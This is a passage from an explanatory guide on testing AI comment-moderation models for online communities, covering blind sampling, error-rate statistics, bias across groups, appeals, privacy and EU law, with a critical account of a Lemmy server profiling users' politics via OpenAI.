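The safest way to collect results is to have the model judge every new comment and record its decisions while the moderators keep moderating as before. One participant in the NixOS thread suggested trying a tool on old posts first. Testing on old posts is quicker, but some of them may have been in the model's training data, and the threads around them may have disappeared.

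Wikimedia gave volunteers a spreadsheet for comparing their own judgements of edits with Automoderator's. Wikimedia's *Create a tool to enable community testing of Automoderator* explains that there was no point in going ahead if communities didn't trust the model to catch enough vandalism with an acceptable number of mistakes. Each language edition of Wikipedia then had to ask for the tool, and its administrators could switch it off. Five editions were using it in late 2024. Lo and Walton acknowledge that the volunteers who respond to requests to judge edits are self-selecting and may not be typical. A subreddit can partly avoid this by assigning the judging to particular people.

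A silent run can't show how members react to the model. For that, the team needs a comparison group, such as the one in *Reference Check AB Test Analysis*. Reference Check is a Wikipedia tool that asks people to add a citation to what they have written. People who saw it completed 10% fewer edits than a control group. The drop was 24.3% on mobile and only 3.1% on desktop, so the average concealed a much larger effect on people using phones. (Some of the lost edits may have been bad ones.)

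After a successful silent run, Ana's team could let the model remove a random half of the comments it flags and send the other half to the queue. The team could then check whether people whose comments the model removed were more likely to complain or stop posting than people whose comments went to the queue.

### Asking two moderators who can't see the answer

At least two moderators should judge each comment in the test, separately and without seeing the model's decision, because people tend to go along with a machine. The Next Web mentions research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted AI outputs 80% of the time. The test should mix comments the model would remove with comments it would leave up. If the team gives Ana and Ben only the removals, they will know what the model decided about every comment.

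One of the judges should be someone other than Ana, who supplied most of the training data, because testing the model against her own decisions rewards it for copying her biases. The judges should also be able to read the rest of the thread, even if the model can't, because a wrong removal is still an error when the model lacked the context to avoid it.

The sample must include comments that no moderator has reviewed. The model scores every comment during the silent run, so the team can draw 300 at random from those the model would remove and 300 from those it would leave up, whether or not anyone reported them. Suppose the judges find six violations among the 300 that the model would leave up, or 2%. Because six is a small number, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the model would leave up 98,000 comments, it could be missing from about 700 to 4,200 violations.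 The team would need a larger sample to know whether the model misses more than the moderators do.

Ana and Ben will also disagree about some comments. Suppose they agree that 280 of the 300 removals were right and five were wrong, but disagree about the other 15. The wrongful share is 1.7% if only the five count and 6.7% if the disputed removals count too. Before the test, the team should decide whether to count disputed removals as wrongful, or arrange for a panel to settle them. If the team waits until it has the results, anyone who wants to use the model will be tempted to choose the lower figure.

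### How many removals to check

Suppose the judges check 300 randomly chosen removals and find none that was wrongful. If the real wrongful share is p, the chance of such a clean sample is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

With p at 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the wrongful share were above 1%, a clean sample would be even less likely. The team can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the share is below about 1%. For a sample of n removals, setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 gives

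p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a team checks a random sample of a model's removals and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 divided by the sample size, which statisticians call the rule of three. A clean sample of 30 only puts that limit at about 10%, and a team that wants a limit of 0.1% has to check 3,000 removals without finding a mistake. Even with an error rate below 1%, a model that removes 2,000 comments could be wrong about nearly 20 of them.

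The limit rises when the judges do find mistakes:

| Wrongful removals among 300 | Real share is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

These limits assume that the removals are a random sample and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. If the model removed 300 comments from a single argument, checking them all would be closer to checking one decision than 300. The sample should therefore cover several weeks and many threads.

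The judges also have to recognise wrongful removals. If they notice only 80% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the rate of wrongful removals at 1.25% instead of 1%. If both judges dislike air fryers, they will see nothing wrong with removing any comment about one.

Repeating the test until a model passes gives a bad model more chances to pass by luck. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model on a new sample of 300 removals each, and 1% of every version's removals are actually wrongful. Each version has a 4.9% chance of a sample with no wrongful removals, so the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%. The developer should use one set of comments to choose the version and the threshold, and a new set for a single final test.

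The result also applies only to the model and rules the team tested. If the developer retrains the model, or its supplier releases a new version, the team needs another sample.

### Checking topics and groups separately

Suppose six of the 300 removals were of comments by Australian members, and none of the six was wrongful. The rule of three is too rough for such a small number, but the exact calculation is easy:

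p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 39%

The model could be wrong about more than a third of the Australians' comments it removes, and the sample might still show no mistakes. To bring the limit on that error rate down to 1%, the judges need to check about 300 removals of Australians' comments. If Australians account for 2% of removals, a random sample would need 15,000 removals to include that many, so it makes more sense to draw a separate sample from their comments. When the team calculates an overall error rate, it should weight that sample by Australians' share of the subreddit.

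Communities have good reason to look for such differences. Gilbert reports that users on r/AskHistorians increasingly accuse each other of being or using AI, and that the accused are often people with disabilities or learners of English, especially from former Commonwealth countries. One was a famous historian and longtime contributor to the subreddit. Moderators have also sometimes banned real people as bots. A model trained on those bans could learn to flag the same people's writing.

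Most subreddits don't know who has a disability or grew up speaking another language, and asking would create a new privacy problem. The team can still compare the model's results across topics, between newcomers and regulars, and between short and long comments. It can also write pairs of comments that differ only in dialect, such as "I'll bake this arvo" and "I'll bake this afternoon", and check whether the model scores them differently.

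The choice of error rate matters as well. Imagine these results from two kinds of thread:

| | Sourdough threads | Air-fryer threads |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable comments removed | 5 | 50 |
| Violations removed | 45 | 450 |
| Wrongful share of removals | 10% | 10% |
| Share of acceptable comments removed | 0.5% | 5% |

The wrongful share of the model's removals is the same in both kinds of thread, but a polite member is ten times as likely to lose a comment in an air-fryer thread as in the other kind. The team should report both rates. Measuring the second requires a sample of comments that the model left up.

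### Appeals and reversals

Once the model starts removing comments, people will appeal and moderators will reverse some of its decisions. The team should keep these records separate from the random sample, because they don't give the model's error rate. Suppose the model removes 1,000 comments, 20 people appeal and 10 of them win. Successful appeals then make up half of all appeals and 1% of removals. If a random sample suggests that about 5% of the removals were wrongful, the model wrongly removed around 50 comments, and moderators reversed only 10 of those removals on appeal.

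People who appeal aren't typical, because they know their comment was removed, know how to object, and think it's worth the effort. Gilbert has seen people withdraw from r/AskHistorians after moderators wrongly flagged them, even though the subreddit has an appeals system. A group that has given up on the moderators might file no appeals.

Reversals are ambiguous too, because a moderator may restore a comment after its author has rewritten it. Each record should include the original text, the reason for the reversal and the name of the person who made it. Appeals are most useful as a warning. If five appeals about air fryers succeed in a week, for example, the community has good reason to draw a new sample from those threads.

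Mistaken reverts also matter to the people whose edits are removed. One of Wikimedia's goals for Automoderator was to give them a clear way to report the mistake or get the edit restored.

### Removed comments that people want forgotten

Someone who posts a comment on a baking forum probably expects the moderators to read it, but may not expect them to keep it for years after removing it and train a model on it. Removed comments include things their writers regret, and sometimes another person's address. Samory faced this problem with public logs, because his collection would have kept entries available long after Reddit's 90-day limit. He therefore shared only the comments' ID numbers. Other researchers have to fetch the text themselves, and they can't if the writer has deleted it.

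A community that trains its own model needs the text, so it can't copy this solution entirely. It can remove usernames and private details, keep the copies for a fixed period, and check for deleted comments before each round of training. Deleting a comment from a fine-tuned model is much harder than deleting it from a library of past cases. Reddit requires companies that license its data to respect users' decisions to delete their posts, but Pixel Envy's *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* questions whether anyone can disentangle a deleted post from a trained model. Retraining without the post would remove it, but few volunteers will retrain a model after every deletion.

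Many communities would also send comments to an outside company, either to train a model or to get its decisions. In the NixOS thread, one participant asked whether moderators were allowed to feed other people's comments to a service like ChatGPT. Another guessed it would depend on Reddit's terms, but nobody settled the question.

### The dispute on Lemmy

The same question caused a much angrier argument in May 2026. *AI-assisted moderation in the fediverse is happening. Now what?*, a post on the blog of PieFed, software for running forums that exchange posts with Lemmy, said that some popular servers had used a script to send a user's comment history to OpenAI. The prompt asked a model to look for evidence of a particular political ideology and its usual tropes. In the example, the model concluded that the user was clearly aligned with the ideology, and hundreds of the user's comments followed.

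PieFed didn't name the servers, but an administrator of one of them replied in the discussion. The administrator said that the script collected only public comments, that people made all the decisions, and that the language model was a test they had run only a handful of times. A couple of its summaries had matched the administrator's own view and a couple had been far off, so they trusted it very little. But the public moderation log linked to one of the summaries as the reason for a ban. The administrator defended this by saying that the summary had agreed with their own assessment.

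This was a poor test. If a moderator cites the model's output when it supports a ban and ignores it otherwise, the output can add weight to a ban but can never prevent one. The prompt was also leading. PieFed asked whether a neutral request to assess someone's politics would give a different answer from a request for evidence to ban them. A team could test the prompt by running it on 100 members whom nobody suspects. If the model reported the ideology in 30 of them, the same result for a suspect would be very weak evidence.

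Many users replied that everything on Lemmy is public and that AI companies collect it anyway. That is a fair answer to anyone who thought their comments were private, but people can accept that strangers will read their comments and still object to a moderator compiling a political profile from them. Some said they would switch servers or ask their own to cut links with those involved, which they could do only if moderators disclosed what they were using.

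### What the law and Reddit's terms require

Two European laws are relevant, and they apply to different people. The Digital Services Act (DSA) mainly imposes duties on providers of online services in the EU. When a platform such as Reddit removes something for breaking its terms, it must normally tell the author why and disclose any use of automation. All but the smallest platforms must also handle complaints, and can't let software alone decide them.

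The act defines content moderation as something providers do, so it's unclear how far these duties cover removals by a volunteer like Ana. If she ran a Lemmy server, she might count as a provider herself, though this is uncertain for a free hobby server because the act covers services normally provided for payment.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to whoever decides why and how to use personal data, which usually includes a comment with a username attached. They must have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest, use no more data than necessary, and tell people how they are using it. If Ana lives in the EU and exports the log to train a model, she may well have these duties. The law exempts purely personal activities, but moderating a public forum probably isn't one. Information about political opinions has extra protection, so a script that profiles users'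 politics is much riskier than one that looks for insults. The extra protection doesn't cover information that people have clearly made public themselves, but this exception may not extend to a model's guess about their beliefs.

EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) is a draft from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) summarises its main message as a warning that, under the DSA, platforms still need a basis in the GDPR for each use of personal data. EDRi (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed the draft's attention to the error rates of machine-learning tools. Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025) reports that, when platforms search for illegal content on their own initiative, the draft recommends safeguards for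 accuracy and advises against automated decisions with legal effects. Such searches can also require a formal assessment of the risks to people's data, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB adopts guidelines on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025). This advice is for platforms dealing with illegal content, so it is only an indirect guide for volunteers enforcing a rule about kindness. The final version was still pending in November 2025.

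Reddit's own terms apply wherever the moderators live. PPC Land (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company announced an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways, so members should be able to tell when a bot has replied to them.

Reddit's 2023 API terms gave developers no right to train AI models on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. A team should check whether the current terms still include this restriction before fine-tuning a model on a log. Running the model on Ana's own computer would keep the comments away from other companies, but the restriction would still apply.
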